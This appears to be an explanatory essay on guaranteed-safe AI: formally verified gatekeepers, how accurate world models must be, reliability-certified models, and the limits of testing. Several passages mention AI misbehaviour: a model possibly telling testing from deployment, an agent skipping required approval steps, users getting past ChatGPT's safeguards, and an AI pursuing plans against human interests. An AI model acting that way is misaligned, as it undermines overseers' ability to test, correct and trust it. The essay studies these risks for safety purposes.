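The theorem also measures danger relative to the exact average over theories, not the world. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The paper treats whether the data are sufficient to recognize a hazard as a separate question. It gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on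 assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says that the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

### Why ARIA changed its program

Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the Guaranteed Safe AI approach. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks that it meets such guarantees.

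In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the program's machine-learning track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so the skills a dedicated team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

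Ammann, who now directs the program, reports in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for this track went to mathematical modeling and verification tools. Ammann adds, as a second reason for the new direction, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's example was a formally verified firewall for connections that control power grids and water systems.

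Neither reason for the new focus is that world models were found not to work. But the new focus does make the modeling problem easier, because a program is already a mathematical object and a proof can apply directly to the code that will run. Ammann points to an earlier US military project in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Some model error remains, because the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

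If AI agents write the proofs and a small trusted checker verifies them, people no longer need to trust the agents' reasoning. Ammann writes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program therefore also funds tools that help people write and audit these, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Other tools would monitor whether new observations still fit the model.

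Ammann lists further open problems for an outside auditor. The auditor needs a reason to believe that a proof is about the deployed system, and may have to check the proof without seeing confidential details. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that auditors may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker standard, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

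### How accurate would a model of society have to be?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* calculates how accurate the world model must be for an AI that makes decisions such as setting tax rates. The paper defines such an agent as aligned if its actions maximize society's expected discounted welfare, where welfare is a type of average of everyone's reported satisfaction. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any given state, its welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

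Their planner simulates random futures in the world model to a fixed depth and asks a random sample of people to rate the outcomes. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a suitable policy exists if, for every state and action,

KL divergence between world and model < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²).

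The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare.

Suppose satisfaction ranges over one unit per step and γ is 0.99, as for the delivery robot. Then ΔW is 100, and a loss of at most 1 requires a divergence below about 10⁻¹³. A model of the robot would have to match Fast's breakdown probability of 0.01 to within about 0.00000005. Estimating the probability from trials with a standard error that small would take about four trillion Fast steps.

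The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For exact planning, the simulation lemma guarantees the same loss with model errors a thousand times larger. Even that accuracy seems unattainable for an economy, because a government can't try the same tax rate thousands of times under the same conditions. More simulations and larger surveys reduce the planner's other errors, but not the error in its model.

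Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the condition is hard to meet and offer a weaker goal, a "safe" policy. They can build one from any black-box agent by adding a filter that blocks actions that might lead to a state where even the best policy would do badly. Like a shield, the filter doesn't require the agent to be nearly optimal, but it needs a world model to recognize those actions.

### Marking where a model is unreliable

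Even if no model can be accurate everywhere, a model could come with a record of where it is accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes general-purpose world models that an agent keeps and reuses across tasks. Each learned part would carry a measure of its reliability, and a verifier would use these measures to decide how far ahead the agent may plan.

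Delgrange's example is also a warehouse delivery robot, trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut with a high predicted reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data don't include the forklifts there. Because the data contain few visits to the shortcut, the verifier marks the route as uncertified. This check would help when a model is accurate on average but wrong about places the robot has rarely visited.

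When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a small probabilistic program describing the situation. A model checker such as Storm would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. The robot would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed, even though a learning agent keeps changing it. The generated programs may also be inconsistent, and repeated verification may be slow. If a program leaves out forklifts, the model checker can't detect the omission, because it compares the program only with the specification.

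### Testing agents that come without a model

Today's language-model agents usually lack a world model that a verifier could use, so developers mostly judge them by testing the policy. Red teams, for example, try to provoke harmful behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

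Statistical tests give a bound on the failure rate, but it is weaker than it may look. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car goes a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That bound has a confidence level of 63 percent. At 95 percent, the bound rises to about three failures per million miles. Neither bound remains valid if the surroundings change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

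A language model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In an experiment by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. All the models could learn to identify it, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique developers use in training, so a model might be able to tell training from deployment. The experiment doesn't show that any model changes its behavior as a result.

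An auditor could combine testing with modeling by fitting a probabilistic model to the agent's own behavior. Suppose an agent must get approval before it emails an attachment, and its log shows that it skipped this step for 5 of 5,000 attachments. The 95 percent upper limit on the skip rate is 0.23 percent per attachment. If a tenth of its emails have attachments, the chance of at least one unapproved attachment in 1,000 emails is at most about 21 percent. For a client who needs attachments in half of all emails, the same model gives an upper limit of 69 percent, without a new test.

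This approach puts the approximation in a model of the agent, which is much smaller than a model of the world. But the model can omit the conditions that matter, just as the robot model left out wet floors. If the agent skips approval mainly when a message is marked urgent, a client with many urgent messages will see more violations than the model predicts. The developer also has to collect a new log whenever the agent's language model changes. And the model of the agent covers only what the agent does, not what happens once an email arrives.

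### Can anyone model an open world?

The main objection to all model-based proposals is that the world may be too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Krentsel and colleagues raise a version of this objection for software written by AI agents. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the general objection and offer three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This works for uncertainty someone has thought to include. An interval for Fast's breakdown probability can account for an engineer having too few records, but not for a forklift that is missing from the model. Allowing for every such omission might weaken the guarantee so much that no useful system could pass.

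In the worst scenarios, an AI carries out a complicated plan against human interests. Their second reply is that such a plan can work only if the AI predicts the world reliably, so if AI can become that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues lends this some support, since it shows that a sufficiently general agent's policy contains a model of its environment.

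But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's model may also be in a form that no auditor can read. The reply also doesn't apply to accidents, which can happen without an accurate model, as when the delivery robot breaks because its model of Fast is wrong.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. If no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing can ensure that it does. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers developed better theory, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

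Testing relies on assumptions too, as the reply says, but not every method needs an equally detailed model. Direct tests can put a limit on moderate risks without describing how accidents would happen. Very small risks require too many test runs, so a model may be the only way to put a limit on them. The bridge comparison also favors modeling more than most of the cases at issue do, because people who attack an AI system look for its weak points, and wind and traffic don't look for a bridge's.
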